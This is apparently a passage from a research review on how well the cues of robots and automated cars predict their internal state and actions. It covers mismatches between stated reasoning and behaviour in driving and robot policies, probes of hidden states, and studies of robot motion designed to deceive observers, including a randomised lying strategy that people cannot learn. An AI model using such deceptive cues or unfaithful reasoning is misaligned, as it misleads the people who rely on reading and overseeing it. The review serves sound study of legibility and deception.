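The reward for consistency made the text a better guide to the path, but the path error was about 4% larger than with a reward for accuracy alone. Some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases as a judge, since its judgements both shaped the reward and produced the scores. In 29% of cases the path still did not fit the stated justification, so a passenger who read it on a screen would have expected a different manoeuvre.

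The text was a much poorer guide in emergencies. The researchers used image editing to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in its text in 18.2% of scenes and in its path in 31.8%. It did both, with the two properly connected, in 7.6% (about five scenes). The best of the other models did so in 4.6% (about three scenes), and these counts are too small to rank the models. If text and path had been unrelated, both would still have been appropriate in about four scenes (0.182 × 0.318 × 66 = 3.8), although the joint score also required a proper connection. When a cyclist fell into the road, a model trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up.

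None of the models had been trained on edited images, so they may do better with real hazards. But a pedestrian most needs the car's text to be right during rare events like these.

### A correct plan and the wrong object

Robot arms can also state one plan and carry out another. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that alternates between writing a plan and moving. In simulated household tasks like those it had trained on, its plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the robot wrote that it needed to pick up the soup but grasped the cream cheese.

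The researchers call any such gap between a plan and its outcome a lack of faithfulness, which is broader than the definition used for the cars. If the text says "pick up the soup", the term covers both an arm that reaches for the soup and fumbles and one that sets off towards the cream cheese. The success rates therefore don't show whether the text was wrong about the goal that guided the arm, or was accurate and the robot lacked the skill to achieve it.

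In their remedy, the policy generates ten possible movement sequences for the current line of its plan, and a simulator predicts how each would end. A vision-language model then compares the predicted final images with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence whose predicted result matches. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of familiar skills. The improvement indirectly measures how often the unfiltered movements had missed the plan.

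Wu and colleagues make the robot's behaviour follow its text plan, whereas most designers try to make a cue follow the behaviour. A plan shown on a screen would therefore predict the robot's behaviour better without any change to its wording. However, they tested the method only in simulation, where the robot could rehearse each movement in a copy of the same simulated world. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, and errors in that model would let some bad movements through.

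The time needed to generate reasoning is another obstacle. In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured an average of five seconds per step for a policy that writes out its full reasoning before every small movement. They cut this to 2.2 seconds by reusing text from the previous step and generating the parts in parallel, and to 0.7 seconds by also letting the arm act while the text updated in the background. The success rate in simulation rose from 70.3% to 80.0% with the first two changes and was 77.5% with all three.

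To find out whether the movements still depended on the text, they interrupted the reasoning after each part and made the policy act at once:

dependence on the remaining text = |action after i parts − action after all parts|

A small difference suggests that the policy did not need the rest of the text. An interrupted policy is in an unfamiliar situation and may act differently for that reason alone, but the measure is still useful for comparing versions. The version that updated its text in the background generally depended less on the text, probably because the text lagged behind the movement. A robot fast enough to work near people might therefore display reasoning that is slightly out of date and less closely tied to what its arm is doing.

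Duan and colleagues also found that the policy's action changed little when they skipped the reasoning entirely. They attribute this to the policy being built on OpenVLA, a model that acts without writing anything. So a policy trained to write reasons can still act without them.

### Reading the policy itself

Researchers can train probes on a policy's hidden states instead of asking the policy to describe itself. Across four models, Buurmeijer and colleagues found that probes recovered the robot's present state much better than its next movement. The probes accounted for 81% to 100% of the variation in hand position. Their scores for movement commands were well below that, and about a third lower on data from real robots than in simulation.

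This is the opposite of what someone who wants a prediction needs, because a bystander can already see where the hand is. Several of the models also receive the robot's joint positions as input, so it is not very surprising that a probe can recover the hand's position from their hidden states.

Reading a choice, such as which object the robot will take, would be more useful. A probe for such a choice computes a score from the average hidden state x at one layer of the network:

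score = W · x + b

W and b come from training on labelled examples. To test whether the score has anything to do with behaviour, Buurmeijer and colleagues change the hidden state just enough to move the score to a target, by adding:

u = (target − score) × W / |W|²

In an invented example with two numbers, W is (3, 4), the score is 0.2 and the target is 0.7. The change is 0.5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.06, 0.08), which raises the score by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. If the robot behaves differently after this change, the direction that the probe reads can influence its behaviour.

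They applied this to π0.5 on a real robot arm, with 50 runs per task and method.

| Preferred choice | Unmodified | Changed instruction | Changed hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a full coffee mug by the handle, not the rim | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for the blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for the oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

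These are the strongest results so far for finding something like a choice inside a trained policy, but they do not quite show that the policy normally uses this direction to choose. A strong enough push can work through a mechanism that a system rarely uses on its own. To justify a cue, the score would also have to predict the choice in ordinary runs, before the arm's movement made it visible. Buurmeijer and colleagues warn that a grasp may not yet be distinguishable early in a movement.

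An intervention can also show that a neuron's label does not predict its effect. When Häon and colleagues tested their word-associated neurons on a real arm, activating the "low" neurons produced the lowest movements and activating the "slow" neurons produced the slowest planned ones, but activating the "high" or "fast" neurons made little difference. The researchers suggest that the model may already have represented its normal movements as high and fast. Even if they are right, an engineer who connected a light to the "fast" neurons because of their label would have no evidence that the light was linked to the arm's speed.

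### Information that the policy has but does not use

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) changed the instructions given to five vision-language-action models to test how much the models use the information a probe can read in them. A probe of each model's late layers identified the type of instruction, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when told not to do a task, π0.5 completed it in 29 of 30 runs.

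How much the models relied on an instruction depended on the scene. In simulated tasks where the visible objects made the goal fairly clear, π0.5 succeeded 91.0% of the time with the correct instruction and 31.6% without one. Where the same scene allowed several goals, removing the instruction cut its success from 92.6% to 5.8%. OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 100% to 96% in the first kind of task and from 98% to 12% in the second. Grant and colleagues conclude that the models encode the instruction and use it mainly when the scene is ambiguous. SmolVLA, a smaller model, was an exception. In one version, it failed every time without an instruction, even when the goal was clear.

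Suppose an engineer used the 99% probe to light a sign that read "told not to touch". The sign would accurately show the hidden states, but the robot would still pick up the object. The probe would have worked, but the engineer would have chosen the wrong state to display.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) shows that the size of a change in the hidden states can also be a poor guide to the robot's action. In the model GR00T N1.7, swapping directions in the instruction, such as "left" for "right", had some of the largest effects on the predicted action but hardly altered the overall pattern of the hidden states. Other changes of wording altered that pattern more and the action less. A robot face that reacted to the amount of change in this model's hidden states would barely move when someone reversed the direction of the task. The mismatch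 was not clear in π0.5, so an engineer would have to check each model separately.

### Where the goal is and where the movement is

Grant and colleagues also located the states that control the arm. They recorded the hidden states of π0.5's action expert during one task, then inserted them while the robot was in a different scene with a different instruction. In simulation, the arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rate was 57.0% for an earlier version of GR00T and 52.1% for SmolVLA, so the result depends on how a model is built.

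When a real robot arm was told to put a soft toy in a bowl, inserting states recorded from a block-stacking task made it stack blocks instead in all 26 runs. The reverse swap worked in 18 of 26 runs. Without inserted states, the robot never switched tasks. When the researchers moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 runs, where it grasped nothing or picked up whatever was there.

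They interpret this as evidence that the policy's movement program is tied to places rather than objects. That claims a little more than the real-arm test supports. The inserted states came from a run with the object in its old position, so they could hardly have contained the new one. Without the insertion, the policy did go to the object's new position. The safer conclusion is that a decision has become a set of movements to particular places by the time it reaches the last layers of the action expert.

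The vision-language part of the network and the action expert suit different cues. In π0.5, a probe on the vision-language part identified the goal 76.4% of the time, and a probe on the action expert did so 62.6% of the time. In SmolVLA, the action expert held far more information about the physical state of the scene. Inserting states into SmolVLA's action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while inserting them into its vision-language part mostly made the arm stall. A cue that names the object should come from the vision-language part, and one that marks where the hand will arrive should come from the action expert. If the two cues conflict, the one from the action expert is probably the better guide to where the hand will go.

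### Which source could predict an action

For a robot with arms, the hidden states of a separate language model are the weakest of these sources. They can give a listener some information about the robot's next words but have no necessary connection with its next movement. A face like the one in *Emo-H2A* would show more about the arms if the engineers drove it from the policy that moves the arms.

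Written reasoning is the easiest source for people to understand, and filtering the robot's movements, as Wu and colleagues did, can make it more reliable. An intervention test is still needed to show that changing the words changes the action. The filter also provides a possible sign of uncertainty, which none of the probes described here does. If the ten candidate movements end at three different cups instead of the same one, the policy has in effect not settled on a cup. Wu and colleagues did not use the candidates this way, but a robot could slow down or look from cup to cup when its candidate movements end at different cups.

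The best candidate for the basis of an accurate cue is a probe on the acting policy that passes both tests, meaning that its score predicts the choice in ordinary runs and changing the score changes the choice. Probes for grasps and objects have passed the second test on a real arm. An engineer could connect one to a pointer light or to the direction of the robot's head, and the cue would then be about as well grounded as Kismet's expression of fear, even though nobody had written a variable for it.

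None of these experiments showed people such a cue and asked them to predict what the robot would do next. Observers of the face judged how well it matched a text, and the studies of probes and written reasoning measured only the robots and models. The blender task would suit a first trial. The unmodified robot chose the banana in 52% of runs and the fork in 48%, so people who predicted its choice better than chance before the arm's movement revealed it would have learned something from the cue. The coffee mug would be a poor test, because the robot grasped the rim 86% of the time and anyone who had watched it for a while could predict that without the cue.

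## What happens when the cue and the state do not match

A mismatch occurs when a cue leads people to a false belief about the robot's internal state. The same false belief can come from the software, where an engineer can fix the cause, or from the robot's body or the observer's habits.

### Where mismatches come from

Sometimes a robot gives no cue to its state, as with the motionless robot that bystanders thought was idle while it was planning. A robot can also appear to be in a state it isn't in. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) mention robots that hesitate before clearing a plate from a restaurant table. The hesitation gives diners time to react, but it makes the robots look uncertain when they aren't.

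A cue can also lag behind the state. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) showed some pedestrians an automated car whose light came on one second after the car began to brake. For that second, the car was giving way without showing it. This delay only slowed the pedestrians down. A light that stayed on for a second after the car set off again would be far more dangerous.

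People can misread an accurate cue. As Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out, an automated car might light up because it is stopping for someone further down the road. A nearer pedestrian could take the light as an invitation to cross, because it shows that the car is giving way but not to whom.

Finally, a robot can have eyes that look as if they see but contain no cameras. Furhat, a robot head, has a projected face that cannot hold cameras in its pupils. A student might hold a drawing up to its eyes even though the camera is elsewhere. Better software would not fix this, because the face itself is misleading. Berzuk and colleagues describe the reverse, a robot that seems to stop watching when it closes its eyes but can still observe through cameras elsewhere.

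### A tutor with scripted confidence

The harm from a mismatch depends on how much people act on the cue. In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) had 40 Swedish high-school students each discuss eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a Furhat robot. Each student chose an answer, heard the robot's answer and four arguments for it, and then chose a final answer. The robot argued for the right answer on six statements and for the wrong answer on the two easiest.

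The team varied how certain the robot seemed on four of the statements it got right. The certain version spoke faster, raised its eyebrows, nodded slowly and said things like "I'm convinced". The uncertain version paused, tilted its head, half closed its eyes and said it might be wrong. In an online check, 59 viewers rated the certain version 5.50, a neutral version 4.45 and the uncertain version 2.86 on a scale from 1 (highly uncertain) to 7 (highly certain). The team had assigned these styles in advance, so they did not reflect an estimate in the robot's software.

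The table shows what happened on those four statements when a student's first answer differed from the robot's. The counts were calculated from the percentages and totals the team published.

| How the robot seemed | First answers that differed | Changed to the robot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 18 | 17 (94.4%) |
| Neutral | 23 | 19 (82.6%) |
| Uncertain | 14 | 10 (71.4%) |

The difference between the certain and uncertain versions was significant in the team's statistical model (p = .001), which adjusted for each student's ability and each question's difficulty. But it is based on very few refusals, and a simple test on the raw counts (Fisher's exact test) gives p = .14. The words changed along with the face and voice, so we can't tell how much the face contributed.

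The robot was correct on all four of these statements, so the students who gave way were right to do so. It always seemed neutral on the two statements it got wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether a confident face leads people to accept more errors, or whether a doubtful face would lead them to accept fewer.

A neutral face gave students little protection against the robot's wrong answers. Students initially disagreed with the wrong answer in 45 of 80 cases, and in 34 of those they switched to it. In the remaining 35 of the 80, they had already made the same mistake on their own and kept to it, even after hearing four bad arguments in its favour. Only one student ended up with the right answer to both statements. Students who used language models more than average were more likely to give in to the wrong answer (p = .038), but this was one of many comparisons.

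González-Oliveras and colleagues recommend that teaching robots show less certainty when their information is less reliable. This is sensible, but it works only if the robot can estimate its own reliability and the estimate is low on the questions it gets wrong. Otherwise, the robot will look just as sure when it gives a wrong answer as when it gives a right one.

### A car that signals and does not stop

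The students never learned which answers were correct, so they had no reason to revise their trust, whereas pedestrians find out within seconds whether a car's signal was right. Kaleefathullah and colleagues put 60 people in a room-sized virtual street where they could walk freely. In each of 50 trials, a car came round a bend at 48 km/h, and the person decided whether to cross. The researchers had explained that a pulsing band of light on the car meant it was giving way, and that a car without the light might or might not stop. For half of the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half, one second after.

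In the first 36 trials, the light came on 18 times, correctly each time. In the next trial, it came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at full speed and reached the pedestrian in less than three seconds. Twelve normal trials followed, six of them with the light, and then the researchers repeated the false signal. They excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that did not stop, which left 53 participants.

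| When the light normally came on | On the road at the first false signal | On the road at the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second before braking | 10 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| 1 second after braking | 9 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

At the first false signal, 19 of the 53 people were on the road when the virtual car passed, and it hit some of them. They had started walking as soon as the light came on and noticed too late that the car was not slowing down. Most of the others seem to have watched the car's speed as well as its light.

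Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early light to make people more careless, but at the second false signal the late light was more dangerous (p = .019). They suggest that people used to the early light had learned to wait and check that the car was really braking. The late light left less time to check and still benefit from the signal. They say the finding needs replication. If it holds up, an early cue both warns people and gives them time to check the warning against what the machine does.

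### What people do after one bad signal

People's trust in the car fell to around 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 immediately after each false signal. It rose again in the very next trials but did not recover completely. In the group with the early light, trust stayed significantly lower than before the first failure, and people also stepped onto the road later. In the group with the late light, the lasting drop in trust fell just short of significance (p = .057), but people also stepped out later (p = .004). Holländer and colleagues reportedly found a similar pattern in 2019 with walking symbols and "halt" signs on a car, where a false symbol caused a sharp drop in trust, which recovered directly afterwards.

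A quick recovery of trust can be reasonable. By the second false signal, a participant had seen the light be correct 24 times out of 25, so it was still fairly good evidence that the car would stop. But a one in 25 chance of stepping in front of a moving car is far too high. The sensible response is to keep believing the light but also check the car's speed before crossing. People who had learned to do this might give the light almost the same trust rating as before, so a questionnaire could miss that they now check the car's speed, which is the change that matters most for their safety.

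The researchers had told people what the light meant, which may have made them more willing to follow it. The simulated car also made no sound, and no one could get hurt. On a real street, people might focus more on the car and less on its light, or not notice the light at all.

### Motion planned to hide its goal

A faulty light misleads people by accident, but Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, made a robot mislead people on purpose. They reversed their planner for legible motion so that it looked for the path that made the true goal seem least probable to an observer. In the earlier example with two cups, if a hand heading for the upper cup dipped through (5, −3), the modelled observer would at that point give the lower cup a probability of 0.88. This detour makes the path 26% longer than the direct one, while the legible curve that makes the upper cup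 equally clear adds only 7%.

In one study, six people drew deceptive paths for a simple robot. 67% of the paths headed for the wrong object and turned away late, 14% swerved between the objects, and 5% stayed in the middle for as long as possible. In an online test with 313 people, heading for the wrong object misled viewers most. The path down the middle gave them no information, yet a surprising number were sure that the robot was "clearly" going to one side.

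The planner also worked on a real robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. However, people can explain away a movement that should correct them. Some viewers who saw the arm turn away from the wrong bottle still did not change their minds. One thought the arm was adjusting its position, and another thought it was getting its hand to the correct angle.

Twelve people then played against the arm in a game where they had to guess which bottle it would take and grab that bottle first. It moved directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, they rated the robot as a better opponent and less trustworthy than before, and both changes were significant. Seven thought it had deceived them intentionally. Of the other five, two attributed the movement to a programmer, and three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons. One player trusted the robot as much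 as before because it had not broken any rules.

### Errors that people can learn from

In their last experiment, Dragan and colleagues tested repeated deception. They showed 51 people six movements of a simple robot, stopping each one halfway so people could guess the target, and then let it finish. One group saw a robot that always headed for the wrong object first. It fooled everyone in the first round, but far fewer people by the sixth. With only two objects, people who notice this pattern can predict the robot's target by picking the other object.

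A robot can prevent this by lying only some of the time. Suppose it lies with probability q, and an observer gains a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess. The observer's average score is then:

trusting the movement: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

assuming the opposite: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

The observer does better to trust the robot if q, the probability that it lies, is below one half, and to assume the opposite if q is above one half. At exactly one half, both choices score zero, and the observer can learn nothing from the movement. A second group saw a robot based on this strategy, which misled people more over the six rounds than either the constant liar or a robot that stayed in the middle. People mostly kept believing it and were wrong when it lied. The comparison somewhat overstates the strategy's advantage, because the robot happened to lie in four of the six rounds,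 so anyone who always assumed the opposite would have been right four times.

Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, extended this to 20 rounds with a simulated robot and 60 people. Their program chose between three deceptive paths and a direct one, and became less likely to pick a path it had just used. Participants moved a slider towards the target they expected. The average distance between the slider and the true target was 0.57 in the first round and 0.50 in the last, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 0.5 is no better than leaving the slider in the middle. When the program picked paths at random, people's predictions improved in the later rounds. After 20 rounds with the adaptive version, everyone thought the robot was misleading them intentionally. They rated their trust in it at 2.2 out of 7 and its entertainment value at 6.1.

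These people no longer believed the robot but still could not predict it, because its errors had no pattern they could learn. A cue that is wrong at irregular intervals is therefore harder to deal with than one that is always wrong. For example, a warning light that fails once a month will mislead people for longer than one that never works. Faults in real robots are likely to be irregular.

### Words and body that disagree on purpose

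In all these cases, a cue misled people about what the machine would do or how reliable it was. Two cues can also contradict each other without misleading anyone, as in sarcasm. In a scene written for *When Words and Bodies Disagree* (Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, 2026), a woman has waited all day for a colleague's report, which arrives ten minutes before the deadline. She replies, "Got it, thanks. Just in time." A lopsided smile and lowered brows turn her words into a complaint.

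A mismatch between a speaker's words and their tone or expression can serve three functions. It can strengthen a message, as sarcasm does, soften one, as when a mother criticizes her son's grades with a warm expression, or reveal a feeling the speaker wanted to hide. In the first two cases, the speaker wants the listener to notice the mismatch, and a listener who goes by the words alone will misunderstand.

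In one study, a language model chose the facial expressions, gaze and head movements for 18 scenes. Its choices disagreed with the spoken words in 4 scenes when it received only the spoken sentence, and in 16 when it also received the preceding dialogue and a description of the situation. An animated woman on a screen then acted out some of the scenes.

Viewers took body language into account. Of 49 people who saw two versions of the reply about the report, 43 thought the speaker had a more positive attitude when her expression matched her words. For the mother's criticism, 46 of 49 thought her attitude was more positive when her expression was warm. In another study, 57 people rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that a speaker was being sarcastic or teasing. The average rose clearly, from 1.98 with matching behaviour to 2.99 with the sarcastic expression, but this is about the middle of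 the scale, so viewers were undecided on average. They had not read the story behind the scene, which would normally help.

Disagreement between a robot's words and movements could make it more readable. If a robot says it will fetch the cup but its arm keeps pausing because it is uncertain which cup to take, a person watching and listening can learn its plan from the words and its uncertainty from the pauses. If the robot adjusted its arm movements to match its confident words, it would hide that uncertainty.

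People trust leaked feelings because they seem involuntary. The animated woman had no feelings to hide, so her "leak" was a cue designed to look accidental. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella warn that others could use the technique to fake sincerity for commercial or political ends. A scripted smile can mislead people too, but many will at least suspect that somebody designed it.

### Three kinds of deception

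Whether it is wrong to build a misleading cue depends partly on what the cue misleads people about. The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception in *Robot Betrayal*. In external state deception, the robot misrepresents something in the world, as the tutor did when it argued for a wrong answer about a circuit. In superficial state deception, the robot suggests a capacity or internal state that it lacks, as the plate-clearing robot does when it appears uncertain. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals a capacity or state that it has, as it would if it closed its eyes but kept recording.

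One action can involve more than one kind of mismatch. A robot that reaches for the wrong bottle suggests a false goal and conceals its real one. The tutor also hid a capacity, though harmlessly. To make the conversation seem natural, the team had it ask students which answer they had chosen, even though its software had already received their choice from the computer.

Danaher argues that hidden state deception is the most serious kind, and that it amounts to betrayal. This is plausible in the case of the closed eyes, because the person undresses when they would otherwise have avoided it, and someone else may profit from the recording. Someone who overestimates how friendly a robot is may still behave much as they would have anyway. Danaher also argues that hidden state deception calls for special protections.

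Public opinion seems to agree with the ranking. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes a study by Andres Rosero and colleagues in which 498 people each read one of three scenarios, one for each kind. In the medical scenario, a robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot secretly filmed a visitor, and in the third, a shop robot falsely complained of pain. Participants disapproved most of the secret filming and considered it the most deceptive. They found the other two about equally deceptive, but generally approved of the lie to the patient and disapproved of the false complaint of pain.

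The study used only one scenario for each kind of deception, so it cannot separate the effect of the kind from the effect of the purpose. The lie to the patient was meant to comfort her, while the filming did nothing for the visitor. People might have judged a robot much more harshly if it had lied about the world to sell something. The approval of the comforting lie suggests that many people judge a deception by whom it serves as well as by what it is about.

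### The case against humanlike cues

A robot's appearance and behaviour can lead people to overestimate what it can do, even if nobody intended this. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) count this as deception and argue that it is wrong when it harms individuals or society.

Judging a mismatch by its harm also covers accidents. If a real car's light failed by accident, the pedestrian in front of it would be in as much danger as if somebody had planned the failure. This view also allows some deliberate deception. Dragan and colleagues mention physical therapy robots that trick patients into exerting more force. This is clearly deception, but on this view, whether it is wrong depends on how it affects the patients. The weakness of this view is that designers often cannot foresee the harm. A smile that helps a shy customer ask for directions may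 lead another customer to reveal something private.

Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger use the term "dishonest anthropomorphism" for humanlike design that exploits people's habit of responding to human features. Berzuk and colleagues make a related argument that explaining how a robot works is not enough for informed consent, because the responses that social robots trigger are partly instinctive. A person may know that a robot is merely tracking their face and still feel that it is listening. Berzuk and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed a robot's lead even when it was a mistake, watering a plant with orange juice in one and going the wrong way in an evacuation exercise in another.

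They also point out that people expect influence to work both ways. Someone who confides in a friend can count on the friend being open to hurt and persuasion too. A robot can respond as if it were affected when it is not. The claim that knowledge does not help is harder to assess. The pedestrians who learned that the light could fail did change the point at which they stepped out, so people can sometimes use what they know about a cue. But they had experienced the consequences themselves, which is different from reading a leaflet.

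### A scale of humanlike claims

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, April 2026) proposes a scale to help designers decide how humanlike a machine can justifiably be for a particular use. The scale ranks machines by what their designers have them claim about themselves.

| Level | What the machine claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
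|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A delivery robot that does not speak | No deception to justify |
| 1 | Humanlike features, but it makes clear that it is a machine | An assistant that reminds users it is "just a robot" | Most uses |
| 2 | Humanlike features and intentions of its own, which it leaves uncorrected | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | Only with a strong reason |
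| 3 | Emotions, desires or a lasting self | A machine that tells a suicidal person it will miss them | Rare emergencies |

The scale requires designers to justify features they might otherwise add by default. Babel and colleagues acknowledge that research casts doubt on whether a robot that keeps denying its own agency can work as a tutor or companion, which is a problem for making level 1 the norm.

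The scale can mislead someone trying to predict a robot because it measures how human a machine is made to seem, not how accurate its cues are. The car with the light band would be at level 0, yet its false signal led 19 of 53 people onto the road. A robot that says "I'm not sure which cup you mean" because its vision system cannot identify the right cup would probably be at level 2, and its statement would be a good guide to what it does next. Removing that statement would move the robot down to level 0 but make it harder to read.

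### Judging a robot by what it does

Danaher rejects the usual criticism of superficial cues on the basis of ethical behaviourism. People can't inspect a friend's feelings directly, so they judge whether the friend cares about them by what the friend says and does over time. Ethical behaviourism is the view that they should judge robots in the same way. On this view, if a robot looks friendly and consistently acts as a friend would, nothing inside it makes that look deceptive. The look becomes deceptive when the robot's other behaviour contradicts it.

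This standard suits readability because it tests whether a cue leads people to expect the right behaviour. The hesitating robot passes if it stops when a diner reaches for the plate. Kismet's fear passes because Kismet escaped when the threat continued. Its sorrow does worse, because people who had scolded it could expect it to remember, and it did not. The shop robot's complaint of pain fails if the robot resumes lifting the same furniture once nobody is watching.

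The view is also compatible with Danaher's harsher judgement of hidden capacities. A camera that records in secret may never affect what the robot does in front of its owner, so the robot can behave consistently for years while its owner is wrong about what it is doing.

Sharkey and Sharkey could accept many of these verdicts, because a person who overestimates a robot will often be harmed when it fails to do what they expected. The two sides disagree about a robot that always behaves as expected. Suppose a companion robot that feels nothing acts as if it cares for an elderly man until he dies. A behaviourist sees no deception. A critic can reply that the man gave up human company for something that did not exist, and that this harmed him even if he predicted the robot's behaviour correctly every time. Accurate cues cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about the value of the man's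 friendship with the robot, not about what the robot would do.

People also need time to see whether a cue is consistent. The pedestrians had seen 18 correct signals before the first false one, so they had good reason to trust the light. Someone who meets a delivery robot once, at a kerb, has no such record. They depend on somebody else having already compared the robot's cues with its behaviour, including in the rare situations where the two are most likely to differ.

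## How to test whether a robot is readable

Someone who meets a delivery robot only once has to rely on tests that other people have done. Those tests need to check whether the robot's signals come from its internal processes and whether people who see the signals understand the robot better. Engineers can check the first without observers by recording the controller's state alongside each signal and counting how often the two agree. The second requires observers, and researchers have tested it in at least eight ways.

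| Method | What researchers ask or measure | Link it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which of these labels fits the robot? | From cue to meaning |
| Free description | What is the robot doing or expressing? | From cue to meaning |
| Movement cut short | What will the robot do next? | From cue to prediction |
| Task speed and errors | How well do people work with the robot? | All links together, without separating them |
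| Rated confidence | How sure are you? | None by itself |
| Questions about the controller | How does the robot decide or learn? | From behaviour to a theory of the robot |
| Gaze cueing | Do people respond faster where the robot looked? | From cue to a shift of attention |
| InStance test | Does a mechanical or a mental explanation fit better? | None (it measures which explanation people prefer) |
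| Recordings of state and cue | Does the cue appear when the state does? | From state to cue |

Only the last method compares the cue with the robot's state, so a cue that an experimenter triggers by hand could do well on all the others.

### Small groups and lists of labels

Breazeal (2003) gave people a list of labels for Kismet's expressions because people describe expressions in very different words and the group was small. A list makes answers easier to count, but the result still depends on how many people gave them. Kismet's score of 82% for joy came from 14 of 17 viewers. A 95% confidence interval shows which true recognition rates are reasonably compatible with such a result. Wilson's formula, which works well for small groups, is:

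interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.824 and n = 17, the result is 0.764 ± 0.174, or about 59% to 94%. Fear was recognized by 8 of the 17 people who saw the pictures, which gives an interval of 26% to 69%, and by 6 of the 7 who saw the video clips, which gives 49% to 97%. The intervals overlap so much that the data cannot establish that movement made fear easier to recognize. Measuring a recognition rate of about 82% to within 5 percentage points would require about 230 viewers.

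The chance level can be misleading too. Random guessing among ten labels is right 10% of the time, but few viewers guess at random. A viewer who can tell only that Kismet looks pleased can rule out every label except "accepting", "joy" and "interest". That viewer will be right about one time in three, well above chance, without being able to tell joy from interest.

Viewers who see several cues side by side can assign labels by elimination, which makes them more likely to guess correctly. Bector and colleagues accept that a chance level of one in six is therefore too low for their four arm movements. A viewer who has already identified the confident arm and the fearful one has two movements and two likely labels left, so a guess is right half the time. The curious arm was recognized by 53% of viewers, which is about three times the one-in-six chance level but barely above the 50% that such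 a viewer would get by guessing.

Free description avoids this problem. Bector and colleagues asked people to describe each movement in their own words before they saw any labels. The most frequent word was "confident" for the confident arm and "curious" for the curious one, but "confused" for the hesitant one. "Confused" could count as correct, since a co-worker who thinks the arm is confused may well react the right way, by helping it identify the object. The score depends on whether it is counted, so researchers should fix the scoring rules in advance and give the answers to a scorer who does not know which version of the robot each person saw.

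### Predictions, mistakes and speed

Researchers can stop a robot's movement early and ask people what comes next. The rest of the movement shows the correct answer, so researchers don't have to judge whether a description is close enough. In the NICO study, people touched the spot where they thought the robot was heading, which let the team measure the error in millimetres. The main risk is that people can guess the answer from the scene alone, as a closed door let them do in the 2011 animations. Researchers can measure how much people guess this way by showing a comparison group the same scene without the cue.

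Other researchers count mistakes or measure time while people work with the robot. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2020) reviews 32 papers, selected from 263, on making the inner workings of robots and virtual characters understandable. It sorts most of the measures into three groups: trust, which is usually measured with questionnaires; robustness, which means avoiding failures; and efficiency, which means finishing quickly. The table counts the papers by result, and some papers appear in more than one row.

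| Measure | Improvement | No significant difference | No statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Robustness | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Efficiency | 3 | 4 | 2 |

No paper reported that explanations or cues made things worse. The results for robustness are the most relevant to readability, because people who understand what a robot will do should make fewer mistakes with it. But people could also make fewer mistakes for other reasons. For example, a flashing light might make them slow down, whatever they think it means. The results for efficiency are mixed. Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that showing and absorbing the extra information may take as much time as it saves.

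They also warn that papers use "accuracy" for different things. In one paper, it meant how well the robot performed after people had taught it. In another, it meant how people rated their own ability to predict the robot's next move, so the two figures can't be meaningfully compared.

### What confidence ratings miss

In a 2011 study, viewers were more confident when a robot showed forethought, but not detectably more accurate, so confidence ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether people can predict what a robot will do. Ratings of confidence and trust can also fail to reveal an obvious design fault. Cohen and colleagues included clips in which a robot's signals contradicted each other, such as text announcing a right turn while the body leaned left. They expected the contradictions to reduce confidence and trust considerably, but confidence was no lower than among people who saw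 no signal, and trust was only slightly lower.

*HiBRIDGE* (2026), which describes a robot that talks with two people, tested impressions and understanding separately. Viewers watched clips of the robot and rated explanations of its behaviour for qualities such as usefulness. In another task, they inferred the behaviour themselves, which the paper considers a more objective measure of understanding.

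Confidence ratings become more informative if people give them as probabilities and the researcher compares them with the outcome. One common score is the squared error:

error = (stated probability − outcome)²

The error for each prediction is the squared difference between the person's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose someone's predictions are right 60% of the time. If they always say they are 60% sure, their average error is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If they always say they are certain, it rises to 0.40. A cue that makes people more confident without making them more accurate will usually increase this error.

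### Asking how the robot works

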